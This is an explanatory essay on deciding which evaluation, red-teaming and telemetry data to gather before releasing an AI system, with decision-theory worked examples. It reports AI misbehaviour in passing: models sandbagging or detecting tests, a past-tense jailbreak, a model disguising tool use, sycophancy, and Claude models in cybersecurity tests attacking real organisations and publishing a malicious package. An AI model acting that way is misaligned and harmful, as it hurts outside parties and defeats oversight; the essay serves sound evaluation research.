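# Choosing what evaluation and monitoring data to collect before releasing an AI system

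## The release decision and the data that can inform it

After training an AI model, a company has to choose whether to release it, hold it back, or release it with limits, such as a smaller group of users or fewer permissions. This choice is the release decision, and the model is the candidate model. The developer bases the decision on evidence such as scores on standard tests, specialists' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and records of how its own staff used the system. All of this evidence comes from before general release, but the decision depends on what will happen afterwards, when perhaps millions of people use the system for their own purposes. No developer has the time, computing power or staff to collect all the data that would help, so it has to choose which data to base its predictions on.

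The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review written with guidance from more than 100 experts, notes that companies and governments base highly consequential release decisions partly on pre-release tests. It also finds no established way to check, before release, a developer's judgement that a risk is acceptable.

### From observation to decision

Suppose a developer has a new coding assistant that reads a customer's code, edits files and runs commands, sometimes for hours with nobody watching. It might delete files it should have left alone or post a password publicly. The developer has decided that at most 5 in 10,000 sessions can include a harmful action (the figures in this example are invented). This limit applies to the rate after release, called the forecast target, which nobody can measure yet.

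The developer can gather observations, meaning any results that might inform the decision, such as test scores, graded replies and logged events. Suppose staff run the candidate model through 200,000 sessions modelled on past customer work. A grader, the person or model that labels each output as acceptable or as a failure, checks every session and flags 80 of them, or 4 per 10,000. At this volume, the grader is almost certainly a model.

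Graders make mistakes, so the count needs correcting before it can serve as an estimate. Suppose the developer tries the grader on sessions whose correct labels it already knows, and finds that the grader catches 80% of real failures and wrongly flags 1 harmless session in 10,000. Write q for the flagged rate, s for the share of real failures caught and f for the false-alarm rate. The estimated true rate is then

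p = (q − f) / (s − f) = (0.0004 − 0.0001) / (0.8 − 0.0001) ≈ 0.000375,

or 3.75 per 10,000. With failures this rare, false alarms matter a great deal. At a false-alarm rate of 4 in 10,000, the grader would have flagged about 80 sessions from a model that never did any harm.

The estimate describes the sessions that the developer ran, but customers' sessions may differ. A forecast therefore has to account for the deployment distribution, which is the mix of users, requests and conditions that the system will meet after release. Suppose 90% of the test sessions were short, with a person approving each step, and had a corrected failure rate of 2.5 per 10,000. The other 10% were long and unattended, with a rate of 15 per 10,000, so the overall estimate was 3.75. If customers trust the new model more and leave it unattended more often, long sessions might grow to 30% of use. The forecast would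 then be 0.7 × 2.5 + 0.3 × 15 = 6.25 per 10,000, which is over the limit, although the estimate from the same observations was under it.

The forecast reaches the limit of 5 when long sessions make up 20% of use, so the developer could release the assistant with a cap that keeps them below that share. But the figure of 15 for long sessions comes from only 26 flagged sessions, and chance alone gives the forecast of 6.25 a standard error of about 1, so the true rate could be under the limit. To make the forecast more precise, the developer would need to run more long sessions, because more short ones would barely help. Whether the extra sessions justify a delay depends on their value of information, which is how much better an outcome the developer can expect if it gathers the data before deciding.

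### Tests that developers write themselves

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, take the least work to repeat of any observation. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published before February 2025 by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, estimates that automated tests take a few days' work, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a write-up. A benchmark records how the candidate model itself behaves, but only on requests written by the benchmark's designers. It might establish that the coding assistant can fix 70% of a set of bugs, but it would not show how often the assistant deletes customers' files, because no customers use the assistant during the test.

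Adversarial testing, or red teaming, takes more effort. Specialists try to make the system fail, adapting their attacks as they learn its weaknesses. At the AI Security Institute, the most thorough version could take several weeks, and testers usually tried each scenario only once. If attackers get the assistant to leak a password in 12 of 50 attempts, the developer has found something to fix, but the 24% rate doesn't predict how often leaks will happen after release, because few customers will be attacking. Red teams also often overlook faults, particularly when they have little access or few resources, so Bengio and colleagues warn against taking a lack of findings as a sign of low risk.

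The same review uses the term "evaluation gap" for the poor match between results before release and behaviour in use. The gap exists partly because many benchmarks do not measure the ability they are named after. A multiple-choice format lets a model reach the right answer by a shortcut, and a model may have seen the questions in training. Some models can also distinguish a test from real use, and in experiments some have underperformed when tested.

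Even a sound benchmark score may predict little about how a model behaves in use. In one study in the review, researchers trained language models further to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable versions. In another study, covering more than 300,000 real medical interactions, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous answers. The review gives no rate for these answers, so the study is better evidence that a gap between scores and behavior exists than of its size. Tests can also miss failures that no tester thought of. For example, researchers got past some models' safety training just by putting a harmful request into the past tense.

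According to Bengio and colleagues, laboratory tests often overstate how useful a system will be in practice, but they can also miss dangerous abilities. Because the errors can go in either direction, lowering every score by a standard percentage would not correct them.

Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, attribute much of the problem to benchmarks averaging over users who differ in how they phrase requests, how they adapt the tool to their work, and whether they trust or ignore its answers. They point out that an 11% error rate, for example, doesn't show what the 11% is a percentage of or which users it applies to. Their paper argues for a testing forum that they are setting up, so they have an interest in finding fault with benchmarks. But the coding example supports their point, because the average of 3.75 hid a sixfold difference between supervised and unattended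 sessions.

### Evidence from real use

Developers can use records of how people use a system instead of inventing requests. But the records available before release always differ slightly from use after release, because they come from an older model, the company's own employees, or the first few customers.

The developer already has logs from the predecessor model. These are a form of telemetry, the records that a system produces automatically while in use, such as messages, tool calls, errors and user reports. They come from the right customers but record the old model's behavior. They can still help predict how the new model will behave. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) forecast how often OpenAI's GPT-5.4 would misbehave in 20 different ways. Its baseline assumed that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's,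 and its far more elaborate method beat that baseline in only 11 of the 20 categories and not on average. However, old logs cannot contain a failure that first appears with the new model. GPT-5.1, for example, introduced a habit of using its web browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search.

The more elaborate method was deployment simulation, which uses the candidate model to regenerate replies in past real conversations. This tests the model on requests close to those it would receive after release. The method requires computing power and some initial engineering, but OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) explains that the company can then reuse the conversations and graders. It could not measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In the main study, Williams and colleagues used only ChatGPT conversations from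 people who let the company use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, the interface for other companies' software, and Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Coding assistants are also harder to simulate, because each session depends on files and network services that the developer must imitate. Running an unreleased model on the live versions could cause the harm that the test is meant to detect.

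Internal use avoids this problem by giving the candidate model real work inside the company. It can produce many records. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI monitored tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months, about 1,000 of which set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate red teaming. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists automatic monitoring of the company's coding tool and of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code). The main burden is monitoring, and the company also risks damage to its own systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of one model exposed failures that existing tests had not captured, and that the company paused access.

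Employees are still unusual customers, and they may not be using the same product as other customers. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, none of which altered the underlying model. One introduced a bug that made the tool keep discarding its earlier reasoning once a session had sat idle for an hour. The bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test and everyday use by staff. Some employees were using a build for trying out new features, and an internal experiment made the bug harder to reproduce. Users' reports let the company find the problems. Another change, an instruction to keep answers short, had passed weeks of internal testing before a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one of them.

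A small first release lets customers use the actual system. Any harm falls on real people, however, and there may be too few sessions to show much. If the coding assistant's rate of harmful sessions were exactly at its limit of 5 per 10,000, a trial of 2,000 sessions would produce one harmful session on average, and none 37% of the time.

A trial can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025 OpenAI was deciding whether to release an update to its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that standard tests generally looked good and that participants in an A/B test (a trial in which a small share of users get the new version) seemed to like the update, but a few expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. The A/B test sampled the right people,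 but it measured their approval, which is a poor way to detect flattery. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response than to the testers' concerns, completed the release on April 25 and began withdrawing the update three days later.

### Why a developer cannot collect everything

A developer's observing system is the set of instruments and sampling rules that supply observations for a forecast. Compute is one of several limits on its size. A chat reply takes a single generation, but a coding session can involve hundreds of tool calls, and the chips that rerun old sessions could be used to serve paying customers instead. Fortune (2026) reported in April that Anthropic and other AI companies were short of capacity.

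Time also limits how much testing a developer can do before release. Bengio and colleagues observe that a developer who delays a release for more testing can lose customers to a less cautious rival. Under tight deadlines, the AI Security Institute ran quick automated tests first and slower ones only if the results looked worrying. This saves weeks, but the institute called it an open question whether the quick tests miss problems that the slower ones would catch.

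The institute's specialists write the marking instructions for automatic graders, which are then calibrated against human experts' scores. Expert labour runs short when reviewers have to find the failures that a grader missed. In the coding example, reviewers could easily read all 80 flagged sessions and throw out the 20 or so false alarms. But there would also be about 15 missed failures among the 199,920 unflagged sessions, and a reviewer picking sessions at random would have to read about 13,000 for each failure found.

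Privacy protections limit who can use some data that already exists. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, explains why the company struggled to track down bugs that were degrading its models' answers. Its privacy controls limited engineers' access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported, according to a passage that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes. OpenAI acknowledges that independent evaluators generally cannot see real conversations at all, which leaves the most informative evidence with the companies that built the models.

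Developers can go back to raw text they have kept, but some events cannot be recovered because nobody recorded them. In August 2026, Anthropic was assembling old transcripts for an outside evaluator when it found a security incident from January that an earlier search had missed. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* covers a lapse that lasted eleven months. The setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from tagging suspicious conversations, according to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary on the company's own account. Anthropic still had the conversations, so it later scanned them with a newer model and had people check 62 that the scan had marked as high-risk. They found no misuse that had given an attacker practical help. The same commentary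 describes an agent that deleted a large number of tasks while running outside the company's monitoring. The execution logs were missing, so staff could not work out what it had been trying to do.

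## What a test is worth to the decision

A developer deciding whether a test justifies a delay can start by asking what it would do without the test. If it would hold the system back whatever the result, the test cannot improve the decision, however accurate it is. If some results would change the decision, the test is worth the average gain from those changes. Calculating that gain requires a probability that the system is unsafe, an estimate of how often the test is wrong, and a value for each outcome.

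### Three tests for one system

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant puts the probability that it is unsafe at 0.2, where "unsafe" means that harmful sessions would exceed the limit after release. Releasing a safe assistant gains 100 points, releasing an unsafe one loses 600, and holding back gains nothing. These figures, too, are invented. Without more data, release has an expected payoff of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = −40, so the developer should hold back. Release becomes the better choice only if the probability that the assistant is unsafe, p, falls below one in seven (about 14%), where 100(1 − p) = 600p.

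A flawless test would let the developer release the assistant whenever it was safe. This would happen 80% of the time, so the test would be worth 0.8 × 100 = 80 points, which is the most any real test could be worth.

Test A flags 90% of unsafe systems, but also 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 systems like this one, 80 would be safe and 20 unsafe, and test A would clear 72 of the safe ones and 2 of the unsafe ones. Releasing those 74 would gain 7,200 points and lose 1,200. The developer would hold back the other 26, because 18 of them are unsafe. The net gain is 6,000 points, so test A is worth 60 points per system tested.

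Test B flags half of the unsafe systems and no safe ones. It would clear 80 safe systems and 10 unsafe ones. Releasing the safe ones would gain 8,000 points and releasing the unsafe ones would lose 6,000. The net gain is 2,000 points across all 100 systems tested, so the test is worth 20 points per system.

Test C never flags a safe system either, but it catches only a fifth of the unsafe ones. It would clear 80 safe systems and 16 unsafe ones, and releasing all 96 would lose 1,600 points. A clean result lowers the probability that the assistant is unsafe from 20% to 16.7%, but release is worthwhile only below about 14%. The developer would therefore hold back a system that test C had cleared, as it would without the test. Since no result changes the decision, test C is worth nothing. If a test has no false alarms and catches a share s of unsafe systems, releasing the systems it clears yields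 an average of 80 − 120(1 − s) points per system tested, so in this example it has to catch more than a third of unsafe systems to be worth anything.

The value of several tests together is not simply the sum of their separate values. Suppose that A and B make their mistakes independently, so that B is as likely to catch an unsafe system that A missed as any other. After A, only 2 unsafe systems in 100 would still be released, and B would stop one of them. That saves 600 points per 100 systems, so B adds 6 points per system after A, compared with 20 on its own. A clear result from B also wouldn't justify releasing a system that A flagged, because 9 of the 17 flagged systems that B would clear are unsafe. The developer should therefore run B only when A finds nothing. If the two tests used similar scenarios and missed the same failures, B would add even less.

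Test C is worth more when used with test B. After B, 10 unsafe systems in 100 would still be released, and C would catch 2 of them, which is worth 12 points. A developer that ranked the tests by their value when used alone would have dropped C.

The value of a test also depends on what else the developer can do. Suppose the developer could make a small release that gains 40 points if the assistant is safe and loses 100 if it isn't. Its expected payoff is 12, which is better than holding back. Test A is now worth 48 instead of 60, because the developer could expect 12 points without it. But test C is now worth 4, because a flag would stop a small release that would otherwise have gone ahead.

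### The general formulas

Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer set out the general method in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961). Ronald Howard developed the idea in *Information Value Theory* (1966), arguing that how much an uncertainty matters to a decision depends on what the outcomes are worth as well as how probable they are. Jackson, Presanis and colleagues write the formulas in terms of losses in *Value of Information* (2017). The formulas here use payoffs, which give the same answers.

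Write d for the developer's choice, θ for the unknown facts that matter to it, and U(d, θ) for the payoff. E is an average over what the developer currently believes, and max picks the choice with the highest payoff. The expected value of perfect information is

EVPI = E[max U(d, θ)] − max E[U(d, θ)].

The first term, where the developer learns the truth before choosing, is 80 in the example. The second, where it chooses straight away, is 0.

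The expected value of partial perfect information is the gain from learning just one of the unknowns, φ, exactly:

EVPPI(φ) = E[max E(U(d, θ) | φ)] − max E[U(d, θ)],

where the bar means "given". Suppose the 20% risk consists of a 15% chance that the assistant deletes files and a 5% chance that it leaks passwords, and that it never does both. If the developer learned for certain whether it deletes files, it could release whenever the answer was no. It would gain 80 points from safe systems and lose 0.05 × 600 = 30 from leaky ones, so the answer is worth 50. Learning for certain whether it leaks passwords would be worth nothing by itself, because the remaining 15% risk of deletion would still rule out release. Once the developer knows about deletion, however, knowing about leaks is worth another 30. So it should investigate deletion first, and no test that bears only on deletion can be worth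 more than 50 on its own.

Real data, y, give an imperfect view of the truth, and their expected value is the expected value of sample information:

EVSI(y) = E[max E(U(d, θ) | y)] − max E[U(d, θ)].

This formula gives the values of 60, 20 and 0 for tests A, B and C. Subtracting the cost of the data from a test's value gives its net benefit, and a developer can compare sample sizes to see which has the highest net benefit.

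Parsons and Bao (2018), in *The Value of Information in Retrospect*, extend the calculation to data that arrive after other data. They take the same difference, but start from what the decision-maker believes after seeing the first results. Test B is worth nothing if test A has flagged the assistant, and 600 × 1/74, or about 8 points, if A has cleared it. Before either test has run, B is worth 6 points on average.

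The value people expect from data beforehand can differ from the value the data turn out to have had. After test A, test B changes the outcome for only one system in 100, but it saves 600 points there, so its expected value is 6 points per system. A manager who reviewed past projects would nearly always find that B had made no difference, and might cancel it for that reason.

The value of perfect information is an upper limit on the value of any test, and it is easier to calculate than the value of a particular test, so it makes a useful first check. *Which AI Use Cases Deserve a Pilot?* (Srivastava, 2026) describes a hypothetical company considering a $200,000 live trial of an AI agent that issues refunds by itself. Perfect information about whether to expand the agent's use would be worth $88,629, so the company can reject the trial without predicting its results. A test that passes this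 check can still be worth much less than the limit. In another of the paper's hypothetical cases, perfect information is worth about $1.14 million, but a trial with 59 planted attempts at improper transactions is worth about $365,000.

### A calculation with real patients

Health policy researchers have used these methods for years. In *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation* (2024), Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues applied them to a statistical model that predicts whether a heart-attack patient will die within 30 days. They fitted the model to 17,796 patients from outside the United States and asked whether American doctors should use it. To make the question realistic, they pretended to have data on only 500 American patients, 43 of whom had died.

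Doctors would treat any patient whose predicted risk of death was above some threshold. A threshold of 2% implies that they are willing to treat 49 patients who would have survived anyway in order to treat one who would have died. The paper uses this ratio to weigh unnecessary treatment against failure to treat patients who would have died, and then compares using the model with treating everyone and with treating no one.

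At the 2% threshold, the model was only slightly better than treating everyone. It identified 41 of the 43 patients who died and spared 147 survivors from treatment. This threshold gives treating one patient who would die the same weight as sparing 49 who would survive, so sparing 147 was worth as much as correctly treating 3. Because the model missed 2 deaths, its net advantage was equivalent to correctly treating one patient in 500, and one more missed death would have erased it.

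More data are therefore worth having. Perfect information would be worth 0.00125 correctly treated patients per decision, and a sample of 1,000 more patients would be worth 0.00101. The United States has about 800,000 heart attacks a year, so the extra sample would be worth the equivalent of 806 more correctly treated patients annually, compared with 1,004 for perfect information. The gains shrink as the sample grows, and beyond about 4,000 patients, more data would do almost nothing to improve the decision.

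At thresholds of 5% and 10%, with the same model and the same 500 patients, more data would have had no value. There was still statistical uncertainty about the model's accuracy, but the model was so far ahead of the alternatives that resolving it wouldn't have changed the choice. A developer who tests until the error bars look small enough can collect too little data when the decision is close and too much when it isn't.

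The calculation leaves out two things a developer would need. It assumes the new patients are a fair sample of those doctors will see, but a developer's test sessions may not be representative of deployment. It also measures benefits in patients and doesn't include the cost of the study, so Sadatsafavi and colleagues don't recommend a sample size.

### Whether AI models look before they deploy

AI agents acting for a company can face the same choice between checking for problems first and going straight ahead. In *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, Tafveez (2026) tested how four models make this choice, using a set of 900 scenarios called SAFE. In each scenario, the model plays a professional, such as a clinical director about to launch an emergency triage system. It can inspect safety evidence first or launch at once. A successful launch earns 100 points, a failure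 after launch loses 150, and cancelling earns nothing.

The scenarios cover five fields and vary four things. The probability that inspection will reveal an issue is 10%, 40% or 70%. The severity of typical issues has four levels, from a mislabelled setting that affects nobody to a bias against a protected group. Looking at the evidence deducts 0, 10, 30 or 60 points, or instead carries a warning that the request may trigger a review and cancel the project. The evidence is a report on offer, a report that might exist, or a pile of old records. Each model went through every scenario five times.

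The table shows how often the models chose to inspect when offered a report. The last column comes from a separate experiment with old records, in 50 scenarios that Tafveez picked partly because models had often skipped them.

| Model | All scenarios | Issue probability 10% → 70% | Severity negligible → high | Cost 0 → 60 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96% | near 100% throughout | 85% → near 100% | 100% → 72% |
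| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 60% → 81% | 51% → 98% | 100% → 32% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 60% → 74% | 39% → near 100% | 100% → 33% |
| o3 | 48% | 40% → 53% | 15% → 89% | 100% → 18% |

Severity and cost made a large difference and probability a small one, although the payoffs suggest that probability should matter a lot. Suppose that every issue leads to failure and that a model always launches if it skips inspection. Skipping then has an expected payoff of 100(1 − p) − 150p. Inspecting, and cancelling if there is an issue, has an expected payoff of 100(1 − p) before subtracting the cost of inspection. Inspection is therefore worth 150p points, which is 15 points when p is 10%, 60 at 40% and 105 at 70%. At 10%, a model should inspect if the cost is 10 points but not if it is 30. At 40%, it should inspect at a cost of 30, and inspecting at 60 would leave it no better or worse off. At 70%, it should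 inspect at every cost offered.

This comparison makes the models look worse than they were, because a mislabelled setting won't make a launch fail. If the two milder levels of severity never caused a failure and the two more serious levels always did, a model that followed the payoffs would raise its average inspection rate by only about 25 percentage points between 10% and 70%. Sonnet 4.6 raised its rate by 21 points, GPT-5.5 by 14 and o3 by 13. The scenarios don't state how likely an issue is to cause a failure, so we can't compare the models' rates with an exact right answer.

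Other results are harder to explain by the payoffs. A threat of cancellation brought inspection back to nearly 100% for every model except o3, whose rate also rose, even though such a threat should make inspection less attractive. Tafveez suggests that talk of obligations makes inspection seem like a required procedure. In a set of borderline cases, replacing the old records with a report that might exist changed 48% to 80% of decisions, although the replacement gave no new information about the risk. The models' explanations don't establish what drove their decisions either. When Tafveez raised the probability of an issue in cases that Sonnet 4.6 had skipped, the model mentioned the change in more than 90% of its explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases.

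An inspection also has to lead to the right action. Opus 4.8 inspected most often, but it halted after only 53% of its inspections, the lowest rate of the four models. It halted every time the finding called for it, whereas o3 went ahead in 12% of such cases. These results come from a single-turn game with stated odds, and Anthropic has since released newer models. Still, a company that lets an agent launch things should probably make the safety check compulsory rather than rely on the agent to judge when it is worthwhile.

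The figure of 105 points also depends on whether cancelling requires an inspection first. At a 70% risk, launching would lose 75 points on average, so a person who was free to cancel without inspecting would do so, and inspection would be worth only 30 points to them. Inspection would be worth most to that person at a 40% risk, where launching and cancelling are equally good.

### When the test does harm

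Besides requiring computing and staff time and causing delay, a test may itself do harm. Gupta, Hullman and Subramonyam (2024), in *A Conceptual Framework for Ethical Evaluation of Machine Learning Systems*, score an evaluation as its expected information gain minus its expected ethical harm and expected material cost. The harm is a weighted sum, with separate terms for injury, loss of privacy, unfairness and so on. One of their examples is Tesla's testing of self-driving software on public roads in California, which drew criticism after crashes.

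Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that built the tests. In six test runs, Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations.

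In four of those runs, Claude attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of live data. In another, it published a malicious package in a public software library. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems installed and ran it. One belonged to a security company, whose passwords Claude then used to get further in. By July, Anthropic had reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic halted all its cybersecurity tests on the day it began its review.

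The six runs were among 141,006 that the company reviewed, or about one in 23,500. Even a small risk of this kind can cancel out the value of a test. If running test B on the live internet carries a 1% chance of an accident as bad as releasing an unsafe system, the expected harm is 0.01 × 600 = 6 points, which equals all the value B adds after A. The calculation has to include harm to outsiders. A developer that bears only part of the loss may be tempted to leave that harm out.

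Cutting a test off from the internet makes it safer but less realistic, and Anthropic has asked for a wider discussion of how to weigh the two. The difficulty showed up in the company's own follow-up, which rebuilt one of the incidents as a simulation. Claude Mythos 5, the model that had published the package, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models did so about 30% of the time, but only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the result implies for real systems.

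Some precautions take little effort by comparison. Anthropic thinks that Claude probably wouldn't have gone onto the internet if its instructions had said which systems were part of the exercise, and that checking the network connections and watching the logs live would also have helped. These measures reduce the risk but don't remove it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model also took a series of unauthorised actions.

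Anthropic first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the model's values. In September, after a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that their targets were real. Its pre-release tests had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. The company learned this from the incidents only because it went back and read the records. The incidents also harmed other organisations, which had not agreed to bear that risk.

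### Working without exact numbers

Nobody knows whether the probability of an unsafe system is 20%, so a developer can try other probabilities and see whether the choice of test changes. The table shows the results for the three tests, with the same payoffs and error rates as before.

| Probability unsafe | Choice without a test | Perfect information | Test A | Test B | Test C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
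| 2% | release | 12 | 1 | 6 | 2.4 |
| 10% | release | 60 | 45 | 30 | 12 |
| 20% | hold back | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0 |
| 30% | hold back | 70 | 45 | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | hold back | 50 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

If running test A means losing 10 points, it is still worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk between about 4% and 53%. Colleagues who disagree widely about the risk can therefore still agree to run it. Test C is worth 12 points if the risk is 10% but nothing if it is 20%, so whether to run it depends on a number that the developer can only guess. At 2%, test A is worth less than the other tests because its false alarms would hold back too many safe systems.

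The same approach works for harms. If an unsafe release caused a loss of 1,200 points instead of 600, test A would still be worth 48 points, while test B would be worth nothing. Test A keeps some value until the loss reaches 3,600 points. Beyond that, even a system that A cleared would be too risky to release, and the developer would need a test that misses far fewer than one unsafe system in ten. For a possible catastrophe, knowing this threshold is more useful than a precise figure for the loss, which would be spurious.

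Some researchers doubt that a single number can capture the worth of a test. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) considers when European regulators may require a developer to run an evaluation. The law obliges regulators to weigh the evaluation's benefits against its burden. The paper argues that one evaluation may be more informative than another about some aspects of a risk and less informative about others, so comparing them takes several measures and, ultimately, a value judgement. It describes weighing the benefits against the burden as an open challenge.

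The paper suggests starting with tests that take little effort, as the AI Security Institute did under tight deadlines. One of its examples, HonestCyberEval, shows a model the lines of code that contain a security flaw. A model that can't exploit the flaw even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack, so the evaluator can stop there. Success is weak evidence of real-world ability, because real attackers get no such help, but it is a reason to move on to a more realistic and demanding test such as BountyBench or CyberGym. This approach saves effort without anyone having to put a price on harm. However, failure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the approach assumes the model is trying, and some models have underperformed in tests.

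When a crucial number is missing, a developer can work out how large it would need to be. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied a firm that paid people $7,806 a month to review recordings of its AI agent interviewing job applicants. Complaints fell relative to other support requests, but nobody could tell how much the reviews contributed, because the firm had reviewed the agent throughout and had no comparison.

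So Zhang and Esposito calculated what share of the drop in complaints the reviews must have caused to pay for themselves. In September the firm received 428 fewer complaints than it would have if complaints had kept pace with technical-support requests since May. If each complaint costs $100 to handle, the reviews would need to have caused 18% of that drop. At $25 a complaint, they would need to have caused 73%. Engineers who know which faults the reviewers found may be able to judge whether 18% is plausible. September is a favourable month to use, though, because the average drop over the summer was much smaller and the share needed would be correspondingly larger.

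### Results that someone can act on

The AI safety researcher Richard Ngo worries that people build many safety evaluations simply because something must be done. Ngo suggests that a good evaluation should measure something researchers can study rigorously, be informative across a wide range of ability rather than around a single threshold, concern a clearly worrying ability, and motivate a useful response. If nobody knows what a result should lead to, Ngo thinks it is often more valuable to work that out than to build the evaluation.

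The last criterion explains why test C was worthless at 20%, and an organisation's rules can make a test worthless for the same reason. In one of Srivastava's examples, a company considers a $140,000 trial of a refund agent. Under a fixed company rule, the planned use is too risky whatever the trial finds, so the trial can't lead to approval, and the $335,104 it seems to be worth is no reason to pay for it. The company should first plan a more limited use, then work out what a trial of that would be worth.

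Zhang and Esposito similarly prove that, for systems already in use, evaluations are worth nothing if a firm's repairs don't depend on what they find, however large the samples. The interviewing firm got new findings about every two weeks, but it changed the live agent only three times in five months. Engineers' time may have been scarcer than information, in which case more reviewing would have added little. Or the firm may just have saved up its changes for a few big updates.

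Applied too strictly, the criterion would rule out data that matter for a later decision. Srivastava's company could spend $15,000 running its autonomous refund agent without letting it pay anyone. This test would reveal nothing about the agent's financial benefits, so it would be worth nothing to the decision to expand. But it would measure the agent's error rate, which could help the company decide whether to allow a live trial with a person approving each refund. If there is no decision to inform yet, Jackson and colleagues value data by how much the data reduce the variance of an estimate.

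Ngo wants evaluations that work across a wide range, which makes sense for the same reason. A single release decision depends only on which side of the limit the system is on, but a developer that expects to release several models can also use a graded score to anticipate when later ones will approach the limit.

A developer can justify collecting almost any data by saying it might be useful later, so they should name the later decision and include its expected value in the calculation. Suppose building test C takes effort equivalent to 3 points, and rerunning it takes almost none. The test is worth nothing for the decision about the present assistant. But if there is a 30% chance that the next model will have a 10% probability of being unsafe, and C would be worth 12 points in that case, then building it now has an expected value of 3.6 points, slightly more than the effort it takes.

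## How added test results narrow a forecast

Data can change a release decision only by changing the developer's forecast. A developer choosing its next test therefore needs to estimate how far the result could move the forecast and how much uncertainty would remain. Both depend on the test's accuracy and on whether it repeats the mistakes of the developer's earlier tests.

### Adding precisions

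In the coding assistant example, harmful sessions must not exceed 5 per 10,000. Suppose the developer starts from the previous model's rate of 8 per 10,000 and thinks the new model's rate could be several times higher or lower. A logarithmic scale suits this uncertainty because doubling and halving a rate move it the same distance in opposite directions, and because it excludes rates below zero. If the developer's uncertainty follows a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 on a natural logarithmic scale, the forecast gives a 95% chance that the true rate is between 1.1 and 57 per 10,000.

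A test now gives a rate of 4 per 10,000, and its error on the logarithmic scale has a standard deviation of 0.5. The precision of an estimate is one divided by its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If the test's error is also Gaussian and unrelated to any error in the starting forecast, the precisions add:

1/v = 1/v₀ + 1/v₁,

where v₀ is the variance of the starting forecast, v₁ the variance of the test's error and v the variance of the new forecast. The starting forecast has a precision of 1 and the test has a precision of 1/0.25 = 4, so the new forecast has a precision of 5 and a standard deviation of 1/√5, or 0.45. The new estimate is an average of the old one and the test result, weighted by precision:

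(1 × ln 8 + 4 × ln 4) / 5 ≈ 1.52,

where ln is the natural logarithm. This corresponds to 4.6 per 10,000, with a 95% range from 1.9 to 11. The chance that the true rate exceeds the limit has fallen from 68% to 43%.

A second test with an independent error of the same size would add another 4, raising the precision to 9 and reducing the standard deviation to 0.33. If it also gave a rate of 4 per 10,000, the chance of exceeding the limit would fall to 33%. With the payoffs used earlier, release is worthwhile only if that chance is below one in seven, which would take seven independent results of 4 per 10,000. Precision doesn't depend on the test results, so before running a planned test, the developer can calculate how much it would narrow the forecast.

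### Errors that tests have in common

Errors in test results are rarely independent. Suppose the developer runs its simulated sessions in batches of 50,000, and each batch produces about 20 failures. On the logarithmic scale, a count of 20 has a random error of about 1/√20, or 0.22, which is a variance of 0.05. The prompts may also be unrealistic. For example, the test projects may be tidier than customers' own code, so the assistant has fewer opportunities to delete the wrong file. Suppose this shifts the result by an unknown amount with a variance of 0.20. The total variance is then 0.25, the same as before.

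A second batch would have a new counting error, but the prompts would shift its result by the same amount as they shifted the first. This shared shift accounts for 0.20 of each batch's error variance of 0.25, so the two errors have a correlation of 0.8. Averaging n batches gives an error variance of 0.20 + 0.05/n. Two batches together therefore have a precision of 4.4, rather than the 8 they would have if their errors were independent, and the standard deviation of the forecast falls only to 0.43. As more batches are added, the error variance approaches a minimum of 0.20 and the standard deviation of the forecast approaches a minimum of 0.41.

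| Data, if every result is 4 per 10,000 | Standard deviation of the forecast | Chance of exceeding the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 68% |
| One batch | 0.45 | 43% |
| Two tests with independent errors | 0.33 | 33% |
| Two batches with the same prompts | 0.43 | 41% |
| Unlimited batches with the same prompts | 0.41 | 40% |
| One batch and a different test with an error of 0.8 | 0.39 | 38% |

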